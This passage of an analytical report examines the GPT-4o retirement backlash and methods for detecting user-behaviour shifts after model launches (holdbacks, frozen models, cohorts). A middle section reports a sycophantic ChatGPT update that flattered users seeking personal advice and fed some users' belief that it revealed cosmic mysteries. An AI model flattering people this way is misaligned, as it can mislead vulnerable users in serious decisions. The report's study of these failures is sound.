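On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, a reporter's account of an evening with OpenAI executives, calls the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history.

Many of the objections were about GPT-5's manner. Fortune (2025) reported that users found it colder, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend. A Reddit user quoted by the programmer Simon Willison accepted that GPT-5 was meant to be stronger at reasoning and coding, but relied on GPT-4o for creative work and "emotional nuance". Another, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. A compatibility score based on right and wrong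 answers would not measure losses like these.

OpenAI soon reversed its decision. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. His post, reproduced by Willison (2025), also said that the system for choosing between models had failed for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the first complaints were therefore about a fault in the launch. Within a week GPT-4o was back for all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the failure to keep offering it "a miss", according to TechBriefly (2025).

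OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its warmth and conversational style. According to OpenAI, their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities, better support for creative work, and controls for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. With these in place, it said, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

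OpenAI didn't say what the 0.1 per cent was a share of. Fortune put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1 per cent of that would be 700,000 people, though ChatGPT must have had fewer daily users. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so if 5 per cent of users paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. The figure also leaves out people who had already left ChatGPT or hadn't used GPT-4o that day. It supports OpenAI's claim that most use had moved elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much the remaining users depended on the model.

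### What the protests can show

Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covered 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6 per cent did both. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights. The statistical evidence is an association between wording about lost choice and wording about rights, but people who write that a company took away their choice are likely to mention their rights anyway.

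Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them into categories. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Both studies show why campaigners objected, but not how common the objections were among ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270.

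Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, studied a broader group through 22,411 comments from AI forums on Reddit. The average tone of the comments, scored from −1 to 1, fell from 0.479 before GPT-5's release to 0.435 after it. The share of comments that raised concerns about performance rose from 11 to 13 per cent. Both changes are small, and only 937 of the comments came from before the release, so chance alone could produce a difference of about two percentage points in the share raising concerns.

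People chose whether to comment, so those who commented after the launch may not be the same people who commented before it. AI models also did most of the study's analysis and writing, which is a reason for caution. In one test, GPT-5's answers had an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, and scored exactly zero for warmth. Shang and Liu treat this as objective support for users' complaints about GPT-5's personality, but answers that short suggest the test failed.

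*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) uses 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 to compare posts about each company's models before and after its releases. After OpenAI released GPT-5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3. Posts about OpenAI had been getting more negative for years, but only by about half a point a month, too slowly to explain the jump.

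The results of the two Reddit studies differ partly because the studies measured different things. Shang and Liu scored the general tone of comments, while Rahimzadeh and colleagues used a language model to judge each post's attitude to the AI model it mentioned. A polite complaint could count as positive in the first study and negative in the second.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that opinion partly recovered after GPT-5.1 arrived in November 2025, mainly because complaints fell rather than because praise rose. The new model may have satisfied some critics, while others may have given up complaining or left. A launch can also change who is posting. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, posts about the company's models rose from 119 to 2,253 and the share that were negative rose by 16 percentage points, largely because newcomers couldn't get into an overloaded service.

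New models don't always provoke a backlash. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 percentage points. The launch also made the Claude Code programming tool widely available, so users gained a useful product along with the new model.

### Should companies keep old versions available?

Users have to relearn how to work with a new version, so there is a case for keeping the old one available. People with working prompts and routines can then test the new version on their own tasks and switch when it suits them. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend that companies keep established models available during transitions where possible. Wu adds that a newer version isn't an effective replacement if it doesn't preserve what people valued in the old one.

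Developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models can use dated snapshots, which OpenAI doesn't update. But Wu notes that the last dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024. OpenAI removed access to the later ChatGPT version in February 2026, so developers can't go back to the version whose loss people were protesting.

One argument against keeping old models is that they take up computing capacity, which costs money. LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes* (2025) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-4.5 to its most expensive personal plan because of the number of chips it needed. But cost may not have been the main reason OpenAI removed GPT-4o. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*, Turley said the aim was to make ChatGPT simpler. In 2026, OpenAI said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most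 people use.

Safety is a stronger argument in this case. Wu reports that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If the company is right, keeping GPT-4o leaves its most attached users with the version that is worse for them. But withdrawing it suddenly hurts the same people. Altman told reporters that only "a very small percentage" of users had such relationships with a model, which could still be many people given ChatGPT's size. OpenAI's statements and the protest posts don't show whether these users were better or worse off once GPT-4o was gone.

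In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This may have reduced the risk while keeping GPT-4o available, but people who selected GPT-4o didn't always get it. Wu found that about 8 per cent of the interpretable protest posts were mainly about interventions of this kind, including changes to the model's settings and safety rules.

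Another compromise is to give notice and let the old and new versions overlap. OpenAI's practice has varied:

| Model withdrawn from ChatGPT | Notice or overlap |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None, but it returned within days for paying users |
| GPT-5, after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025 | Three months alongside its replacement |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days' notice, six months after GPT-5 became the default |
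| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days' notice |
| o3, August 2026 | 90 days' notice |

OpenAI kept GPT-5 available alongside GPT-5.1 so that people could compare the two and switch at their own pace, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers got an extra seven weeks to use GPT-4o in customised assistants.

More time before a model is withdrawn helps people who need to rewrite prompts or test a replacement, but it may do less for people attached to the old version. In Wu's data, the protest peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, after users had had six months to get used to its successors.

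## Why are these shifts so often missed before launch?

Some of the people who protested against GPT-4o's retirement had relied on it for comfort or advice, and OpenAI had been slow to plan for that kind of use. In its longer explanation of the sycophantic update in May 2025, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". The company had seen less of this a year before, and at the time such use "wasn't a primary focus".

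OpenAI gave no figures, but companion-like use also grew in the donated ChatGPT histories described earlier. This growth made the update's flattery more serious, because flattery can do far more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A person asking whether to cut off a relative isn't malicious and may not be in crisis, so these tests could easily miss the conversation.

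### The data don't exist yet

To learn how people will adapt to a new model, a team needs records of its use, which begin at launch. In 2021 and 2022, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintained models for products such as advertising, chatbots and self-driving cars (*Operationalizing Machine Learning*, 2022). One said that engineers don't have a good idea of how a model will behave in production, meaning live use, "until production". That remark became the title of the study's later version, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). The researchers recruited through their own networks and online forums, and the interviews predate ChatGPT, but the problem does not depend on the kind of model.

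Many teams test a new model in shadow mode, where it processes live requests but users see only the current model's answers. Shankar and colleagues point out that this can't evaluate a product with a feedback loop, since nobody can click on a recommendation they never see. Chatbot users write their requests for the version they know, so shadow mode also can't show how they would adapt to a new one. In the image-generator experiment described earlier, running old prompts on the new model captured only about half of the improvement.

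A team can also use language models to simulate users. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which simulated copies of real people predicted those people's answers better than chance, but reproduced only some of the patterns that experiments had found in the people themselves. Chou and colleagues, experimenters at universities and technology companies, disagree among themselves about whether simulation can replace live experiments. Simulation seems least likely to work for uses that nobody has thought of yet, because the simulator learned from records of older products.

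Evidence can be slow to arrive even after launch. An engineer at a small finance company told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on the model's predictions came at least two weeks late, and sometimes never came.

### Tests cover the uses a team already knows

Chou and colleagues give the example of a two-week experiment on a coding agent. During the test, people use it for routine debugging, but after launch they also use it for migrations (moving a body of code to a new language or system).

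Suppose 90 per cent of the test tasks are debugging and 10 per cent are new features. The agent succeeds at 80 per cent of the debugging tasks and 50 per cent of the new features, so its overall success rate is 77 per cent. If the team expects an even split after launch, it can weight the two rates equally and predict 65 per cent.

If migrations make up 30 per cent of real use, and the rest is split evenly between debugging and new features, the overall success rate could be anything from 46 per cent, if every migration fails, to 76 per cent, if every one succeeds. Reweighting the test results can't narrow this range because the test contains no migrations. Testing a million more people wouldn't help either if they also brought only debugging and new features.

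Reweighting also assumes that people will keep doing each task the same way. Chou and colleagues note that some users get better at prompting, while others have a bad early experience and don't come back even after the model improves.

Teams update their tests with failures from live use. This stops a failure from recurring, but users have to run into it first. Ten of the 18 engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study described adding live failures to the data they test on, and at one company three people met weekly to review a queue of failed predictions.

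### Tests end early and over-represent keen users

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last between three days and three months, and an earlier review of 13 organisations found that most ran for two weeks or less.

Users are often still adjusting when a test ends. Some try a feature because it is new and then lose interest (a novelty effect), while others do badly at first because they are used to the old version (a primacy effect). *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) calls both "user learning". It adds that averages over active users can miss a change's full effect if the change also affects who stays.

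The workshop's participants said that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily visits. If the effect builds up along a smooth exponential curve, a one-week test will show about 15 per cent of it and a two-week test about 28 per cent.

A short test does usually get the direction right. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. But the size of an effect often changes, and sometimes the direction does too:

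| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora changed how many adverts it played | Measurable effect after two months | Effect could more than double after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking | More activity after one month, such as 0.4% more impressions | Less activity after two years |
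| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

The last three rows all involve quality. People respond to clickbait immediately but take months to tire of it. Flattery from a chatbot could work the same way, and if it does, a short A/B test would be especially likely to miss it. These examples come from feeds and notifications, though, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic evidence is scarce. Published work probably overstates reversals because they are interesting, and companies tend to end experiments early when the effects are very large, so the experiments that run long aren't typical.

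Short tests also over-represent frequent users. Suppose a product has 1,000 people who use it every day and 1,000 who each have a one-in-30 chance of using it on any given day. A two-week test will include all the daily users but only about 380 of the occasional ones, so daily users will make up 73 per cent of the sample even though they are half the population.

The first people to try a new feature can be unusual in ways that are hard to guess. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that 6.1 per cent of one shopping platform's users had adopted its assistant by July 2025. These adopters spent more than twice as long logged in as other customers. Adoption was also higher among women and older people, the reverse of the usual pattern for general AI tools. A team that designed the assistant around these first users would have learned mostly about its most loyal customers.

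Surveys of established users may also miss people who disliked the product and stopped using it. More than half of the ChatGPT users in Awan and colleagues' survey had used it for over 18 months, while more than half of the DeepSeek users had used it for less than six. Any comparison of the two groups' satisfaction is therefore partly a comparison between people who chose to stay and people who are still trying something new.

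Longer tests would still miss some of these shifts, because a test can enrol only the users a product already has. In Hicke and Tomlinson's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), the study of Bing Copilot described earlier, newcomers accounted for most of the change over six months.

### Gradual change sets off no alarm

Monitoring software typically raises an alarm when a number moves too far from a reference value, so a slow change may never trigger one. A manager at a large advertising company told Shankar and colleagues that users' behaviour "changes very steadily", with "no sudden change" after any one launch. Trying out a new idea there took more than three months, and by then some features no longer made sense.

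In the hypothetical writing assistant's log, reports grew from 20 to 50 per cent of requests between January and July, a rise of just over one percentage point a week. An alarm set to go off when the share changes by five points from one week to the next would stay silent. An alarm with the same threshold that compares each week with January would go off in the fifth week and every week after that, until somebody reset it or turned it off.

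Engineers learn to ignore alarms. If a team tracks 100 independent measures, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, the team has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each week. An engineer who worked on recommendations said that about 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action and that people typically ignored most of them.

Several of the engineers weren't worried about slow change because they retrained their models often, in one case every day. That can work for a recommender, but it also prevents the drop in accuracy from which the team would have learned that people were changing. Retraining that often is harder with a chatbot. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

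Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Of these, 77 per cent monitored their live systems and 70 per cent had run into problems with them. About three-quarters of those who monitored reported problems, compared with about half of those who didn't. Monitoring may reveal problems that other teams miss, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong. The comparison is rough because only about 20 people didn't monitor.

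Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most live models had no monitoring. Both results can be right, since someone who monitors one model may not monitor others.

Naveed and colleagues' survey has limits. About four-fifths of the respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. Only 34 per cent answered the question about the difficulties of monitoring. The problems they reported also included slow responses and overloaded servers, and the results don't separate changes that a model caused in its data from other changes in that data. The survey therefore shows that live systems often go wrong, but not how often they do so because users adapt.

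### Several causes act at once

A team that notices a change may still be unable to explain it. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Teams found it nearly impossible to link a change in a model to a change in business results, because the effects were small and both the system and its surroundings kept changing. One participant said it was easy to detect movement in the numbers, but that they "naturally go up or down".

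*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) shows how one set of figures can fit several explanations. It covers 114 days of use of M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant, in mid-2025. Over that period, the share of use spent looking up information fell, and the share spent refining written content rose. The paper attributes this to users beginning to treat the assistant as a collaborator, which would be a model-induced shift. But the shares cover all users, so newcomers could have produced the same pattern, as they did at Bing Copilot. Programming's share also fell, possibly because people had moved to tools such as GitHub Copilot, which would be an external shift for the chat assistant's team. The paper treats this explanation as unconfirmed.

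Changes in users can also cancel each other out. Suppose users of the writing assistant learn to write better requests, which raises approval by four points, while a rival's product raises their standards, which lowers it by four points. The approval chart stays flat, and the team may conclude that users haven't changed.

When a team misjudges what caused a shift, the mistake carries over into the next launch. In one focus group, a participant said their model was often retrained on data from a temporary event and then did worse once the event had passed. More generally, a team that doesn't know how much of the last shift its own model caused has little evidence for forecasting the next one.

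### The measure of success changes too

A shift appears as a difference between two measurements, so a team that changes what it measures in between can easily miss it. An engineer in Shankar and colleagues' study had an experiment that was producing a large gain on the company's main product measure. The team abandoned it after the company changed its priorities, which could move between revenue, installations and clicks.

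Measures can also differ within a team. At a retail company, every engineer working on one model had a slightly different copy of the evaluation code, so two people could reach different conclusions about the same version of the model.

Some of these revisions are sensible, because a test that gains harder cases as users find them describes current use better than a fixed one. But once the test has changed, a score of 90 in July may reflect a better model than a score of 92 in January, and nobody can tell without running both models on the same test. Chou and colleagues agree that evaluation has to change as people find new uses for a product, and they want every measure to have a clear role in decisions. They disagree about how to keep the number of measures under control.

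### Each team sees one part

The teams in Leest and colleagues' focus groups divided the work of monitoring. Data engineers usually checked the incoming data, machine-learning engineers watched the model's predictions, and business analysts watched the decisions that followed. Problems often involved more than one of these areas. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in how source data entered the system. A change in what users want may take even longer to trace, because it isn't a fault in any one team's part of the system.

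Many teams relied on informal warnings instead. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant, whose team heard from colleagues when the model's output looked odd. This can work well when colleagues use the product themselves, but is less likely to catch what strangers do with it in private. Leest and colleagues did not check what people said in the sessions against dashboards or incident records, so some practices may be missing from their account.

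People in different jobs also look for different problems. For *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (2022), Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi interviewed 13 practitioners. All of them mentioned tracking a model's performance and changes in its data. Five also emphasised fairness and bias, and one of those five thought a bank's risk manager would care about these. Some interviewees built monitoring tools for a living, so the group probably thought about monitoring more than most practitioners do.

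Some researchers at OpenAI were already studying emotional reliance and "mirroring", but the company did not yet require anyone to test for them before approving a launch.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

People had predicted this problem, although OpenAI was right to conclude from the episode that it "can't predict every issue". *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a late-2025 New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, according to Khaleej Times' copy of the article. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preference often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

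People also showed early signs of becoming personally involved with ChatGPT. A new voice feature in May 2024 had prompted OpenAI's first study of how the chatbot affected users. So the company had reason to expect that training a model on approval could make it more agreeable and that some people would form a close relationship with it.

OpenAI had not predicted when this would become a serious problem, how large it would be or what form it would take. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and reports that the company "did not see the scale" of the disturbing conversations, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. One of the first signs came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing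 mysteries of the universe. Someone who had only a general warning about sycophancy would not have known to look for this kind of reaction.

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-3, an earlier language model. It had studied the risk of people using such models for political influence campaigns. In *language model safety and misuse*, it reported stopping hundreds of people who had tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It hadn't anticipated some of these purposes, and others were more common than it had expected.

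The direction of a shift isn't always predictable. Bing Copilot users narrowed their uses while heavy ChatGPT users broadened theirs, and podcasters' use of "delve" rose and then fell. Predictions also look better in hindsight, because people remember the ones that came true. A company that listed 50 possible problems did foresee the one that occurred, but the list may not have helped it decide what to work on. To decide that, it needed some idea of how large each problem would be, which is the hardest thing to predict.

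This defence is fair for some of what OpenAI missed, but weak for launching without a test for sycophancy. A team can run such a test knowing only the direction of the risk, by giving the model a mistaken opinion and checking whether it agrees. The growth in people asking for personal advice was harder to plan for, because it depended on the choices of hundreds of millions of people. Even so, OpenAI could have prepared for the possibility without knowing how common this use would become.

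## What can a team measure and plan for?

A team can't forecast every way people will use a model, but it can plan to notice changes early and may be able to find the cause. Most methods for doing this keep something constant for comparison, such as an old model, a set of saved answers or a group of users who don't get an update.

### Subtracting the drift in standards

Suppose users reject more of the hypothetical writing assistant's answers in July than in January. To find out whether the assistant got worse, the team can keep a few old versions frozen and send them a small random share of requests, without telling users which version answered. If users also reject more of the frozen models' answers, something other than the models has changed. The team estimates this drift each month and subtracts it from the assistant's own figures. In an invented example:

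| | January | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen models' answers that users reject | 22% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| Drift since January, in points | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Assistant's answers that users reject | 17% | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Assistant's figure minus the drift | 17% | 17% | 14% | 14% |

The team updated the assistant in April. The raw figures give little sign that this helped, but the corrected ones fall by 3 points.

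Chen and colleagues tested this correction on the Chatbot Arena votes, in which people had grown harsher towards unchanged models. For each of 18 frozen models, they estimated the monthly drift using only votes on pairs that didn't include that model. Before the correction, rejections rose clearly for 17 of the 18, and the average trend was 1.40 percentage points a month. A company tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse. Subtracting the drift cut the average trend to 0.19 points, although rejections still rose clearly for three models and fell clearly for one.

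This is a good result for such a simple method. But every model in the test was frozen, so the test doesn't show how well the correction works for a product that keeps changing. The frozen models should be roughly as good as the product because, on the bell curve used earlier, the same rise in standards adds more rejections for a bad product than for a good one. As the product improves, the team will need newer frozen models, and it should run the old and new ones side by side for a while to link the two sets of figures.

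Subtracting the drift can hide a problem that matters to customers. Suppose a law firm that uses the assistant starts to require sources in every letter. The assistant and the frozen models all leave sources out, so rejections rise equally for all of them, and the corrected figure stays flat even though the firm can't use the letters. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, because the corrected figure helps a team decide whether an update worked, while the raw figure gives a better idea of whether customers will stay.

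Frozen models also receive new requests, so users reject more of their answers if the requests get harder. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter comparison that uses saved answers to saved requests. If the rejection rate for the saved answers were 4 points higher in July than in January, then about 4 of the 7 points of drift in the table would come from stricter judgement and the other 3 from different requests. But people may judge an answer to someone else's old request differently from one they need today. The comparison also can't separate higher expectations from greater needs, since the law firm would now reject an old letter without sources too. The team has to ask its customers which of the two has changed.

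### Following groups of users

A change in who uses a product can look like a change in how individual users behave, as it did at Bing Copilot. To tell the two apart, a team can follow cohorts, which are groups of users who joined in the same period.

Suppose people who started using an assistant in January write requests averaging 10 words at first and 14 words by July. They may have learned to write longer requests from the assistant or elsewhere. If people who join in July write requests averaging 13 words on their first day, they can't have learned this from using the assistant. Provided the two cohorts are otherwise alike, about 3 of the 4 extra words probably come from outside influences, and at most 1 from experience with the assistant.

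Chen and colleagues did something similar with Arena's voters. Rejections by the same voters rose by 1.90 points a month, but by only 1.50 after adjusting for how many votes each person had already cast. So about a fifth of the rise was associated with experience on the site, and the rest with the date.

If many people leave a cohort, their absence can distort its figures, so the team should compare the July figures with the January figures for the same people and keep a separate record of who left. A change can also be hard to interpret. Chou and colleagues point out that longer sessions with a coding assistant could mean that users are delighted or frustrated. A team can check which by reading some of the sessions.

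### Holding some users back

A team can measure a model's effect more directly by keeping a holdback group, like Netflix's, on the old version for months. The team picks these users at random, and they experience the same seasons, news and rival products as everyone else, so a lasting difference between the two groups should come from the new version.

Some effects appear slowly. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, less relevant results. These users worked harder to refine their queries to complete the same tasks, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that counted only queries in the first week might have mistaken the worse results for a success. In a YouTube experiment that made home-page recommendations more varied, the number of daily viewers rose, and the effect was still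 growing after four months.

A team can also keep the holdback group on an unchanged version and use it as a baseline for later updates. Suppose users in this group reject 17 per cent of answers in January and 23 per cent in July, while users of the updated version reject 20 per cent in July. The updates have then reduced rejections by 3 percentage points, and the 6-point rise in the holdback group must have another cause, such as a rival's product launch.

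Holdbacks require engineers to maintain the old version, and some users miss out on improvements. The results can also be hard to interpret. Many companies keep updating the main version during the experiment, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates rather than the effect of each one. A holdback group that contains only January's users provides no data on people who join later, so the team should keep assigning a share of new users to it.

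Comparing users with a holdback group fails when users influence one another. Suppose 10 per cent of a firm's staff open their emails with a stock phrase. Half of the staff get a new assistant that favours the phrase, and the share of them using it rises to 40 per cent. Their colleagues in the holdback group see the phrase in their inboxes, and the share of them using it rises to 25 per cent. The difference between the groups is 15 points, although use among people with the assistant has risen by 30 points.

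Influence between users can also make an effect look too large. Suppose 100 freelancers compete for 100 jobs, and the half with a better assistant win 60 of them while the others win 40. The assistant appears to increase the number of jobs won by 50 per cent. But if all 100 freelancers had it, there would still be only 100 jobs, so on average they would win no more than before.

A team can reduce this problem by assigning whole firms or regions, instead of individuals, to a version. This leaves far fewer independent cases to compare, and 10,000 users in 50 firms may provide little more information than 50 independent users would. It also doesn't help when influence spreads through the whole public, as happened with the word "delve".

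Retraining every version of a model on everybody's data can also make it harder to see how the versions differ, as it could have done at Netflix. A team can instead train each version only on its own group's data, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that the experiment may then differ from what happens after launch, when one model learns from everyone.

A team that can't wait a year can try to predict the long-term effect from an early one. The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop found it hard to improve on the simplest method, which is to use the early effect on the measure the team cares about. More elaborate methods use ordinary records to estimate how early behaviour relates to later behaviour. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, a range of these methods often gave biased estimates, some in the wrong direction.

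Using an early measure to make decisions can also ruin it. One participant described how a team might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60.

### Testing a new version before and during launch

Chou and colleagues describe an "evidence ladder" for new ideas. A team screens them with simulations and stored data, tests the promising ones on real users, and uses long holdbacks to measure cumulative effects, though not every decision needs every step.

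Shadow evaluation, called shadow mode in the previous section, comes just before real users see a new version. The new and current versions answer the same live requests, so the team can compare them case by case for quality, safety and computing cost. Suppose the current version handles 800 of 1,000 requests correctly and the new one handles 830. The comparison might show that the new version fixed 50 failures but introduced 20 new ones, which the team couldn't tell from the totals alone.

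A team could also run an old version of the model on this month's requests without showing users its answers. If its scores fall although the grading method hasn't changed, the requests have probably become harder for it. Unlike the frozen-model method, this doesn't give users outdated answers.

Shadow evaluation can't show how users would adapt to a new version. In a conversation, the problem begins with the user's second message, which replies to an answer that the new version didn't write. Agents are even harder to test this way because two versions can't both send the same email or edit the same file without interfering with each other.

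A team has to release the new version to some users to see how they adapt to it. In a staged release, it might upgrade a randomly chosen quarter of users each month. In the third month, one quarter has had the new version for two months, another has had it for one month, a third has just received it, and the last is still waiting. Comparing these groups on the same day shows how the effect changes with experience, separately from the effects of the season or a rival's launch. When the rollout ends, the team will miss slower effects unless it keeps a holdback group of users on the old version.

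A staged release also limits the harm from an unexpected fault. Chou and colleagues recommend guardrail measures, which can stop a launch even if average quality has improved. But a small first stage can easily miss rare problems. If 1,000 people try the new version and none has a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. For a product with a million users, that would be 3,000 people.

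Announcing a new version in advance can reveal uses the team didn't know about, because people who depend on the old version have a reason to speak up. The people who reply may not be typical, though, and the announcement itself may change behaviour, just as job applicants in an earlier experiment presented themselves differently once they expected an AI to assess them. If the team announces the new version two weeks before releasing it, any change in behaviour during those two weeks can't come from the new version's answers, so measuring it would help to separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the model.

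The team needs to record what it tried, on which users and with which model version, so that later launches can benefit. Chou and colleagues want these records to include ideas that were abandoned or gave inconclusive results, because otherwise the records will mostly contain successes and memorable failures.

### Recording what the model predicted

The methods so far compare versions or groups, but a team can sometimes estimate a model's effect from a single version's records, if they include both what the model predicted for each person and what happened. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows when this is possible.

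A team can model the outcome as Y = g(X, Ŷ) + noise, where X is the information the model has about a person, Ŷ is its prediction and Y is what happens. The prediction depends on X and can also affect Y, as when a bank charges a higher interest rate to someone its model predicts will default. The team wants to know what Y would be for the same X if the prediction were different.

Suppose a bank gives each applicant a risk score x and predicts a default rate of exactly x. Its records show that the actual default rate is 0.9x. At least three formulas fit these records perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen if a new model halved every prediction:

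| Formula for the default rate | Default rate at x = 0.4 now | With predictions halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9x (the prediction has no effect) | 36% | 36% |
| 0.5x + 0.4Ŷ | 36% | 28% |
| 0.1x + 0.8Ŷ | 36% | 20% |

Collecting more records of the same kind won't resolve the question, because everyone with the same score gets the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for models that follow a fixed rule, and identify three situations in which a team can overcome it.

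The simplest option is to add randomness to the predictions. If the bank randomly raises or lowers each prediction by 0.05, some applicants with x = 0.4 will get a prediction of 0.35 and others 0.45. Under the second formula, 34 per cent of those given 0.35 and 38 per cent of those given 0.45 would default, a gap of 4 points. The gap would be zero under the first formula and 8 points under the third. The bank would need a few thousand applicants in each group to be fairly sure of detecting a 4-point gap. It would also be charging people different interest rates at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulations for lenders are an obstacle to this.

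A cutoff can serve the same purpose without randomness. Suppose a hospital system warns staff about patients whose predicted risk is at least 50 per cent. Patients at 49 and 51 per cent are nearly alike, but staff receive a warning only about those at 51. If patients just above the cutoff deteriorate markedly less often than those just below it, the warnings are probably preventing some of the deterioration. This comparison would help the hospital described earlier, whose successful warnings looked like false alarms. However, it shows the effect only for patients near the cutoff. Applying the result to patients at 90 per cent means assuming that warnings help them just as much.

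The third possibility is that the model's predictions follow a more complicated pattern than people's underlying behaviour does. If the default rate would rise in a straight line with x without the model, but the bank's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the default rate must come from the predictions. This seems the riskiest of the three in practice, because the bank has to know that the underlying relation is a straight line. If that relation is curved, the bank will mistake the curve for an effect of its model.

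Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census records with simulated reactions to predictions. When the model followed a fixed rule with none of these features, forecasts about a new model were worse if the analysis included the original model's predictions than if it left them out. In each of the three favourable situations, the forecasts were about as accurate as if the data had come from the new model. Even a small amount of randomness was enough for this accuracy. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for real people.

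The method assumes that predictions change outcomes but not inputs, so it doesn't cover people who change their behaviour to get a better score, as participants did in the Kenyan experiment. Like holdbacks, it also fails if a prediction about one person affects someone else. Chatbots have an advantage because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A team that stores the answers could use this variation, though answers can differ in far more ways than a single number can.

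Practitioners in Naveed and colleagues' survey said that logs and measurements strained storage and that monitoring tools were hard to set up. Many still checked their models by hand because they had no suitable automatic tool.

### What the law requires

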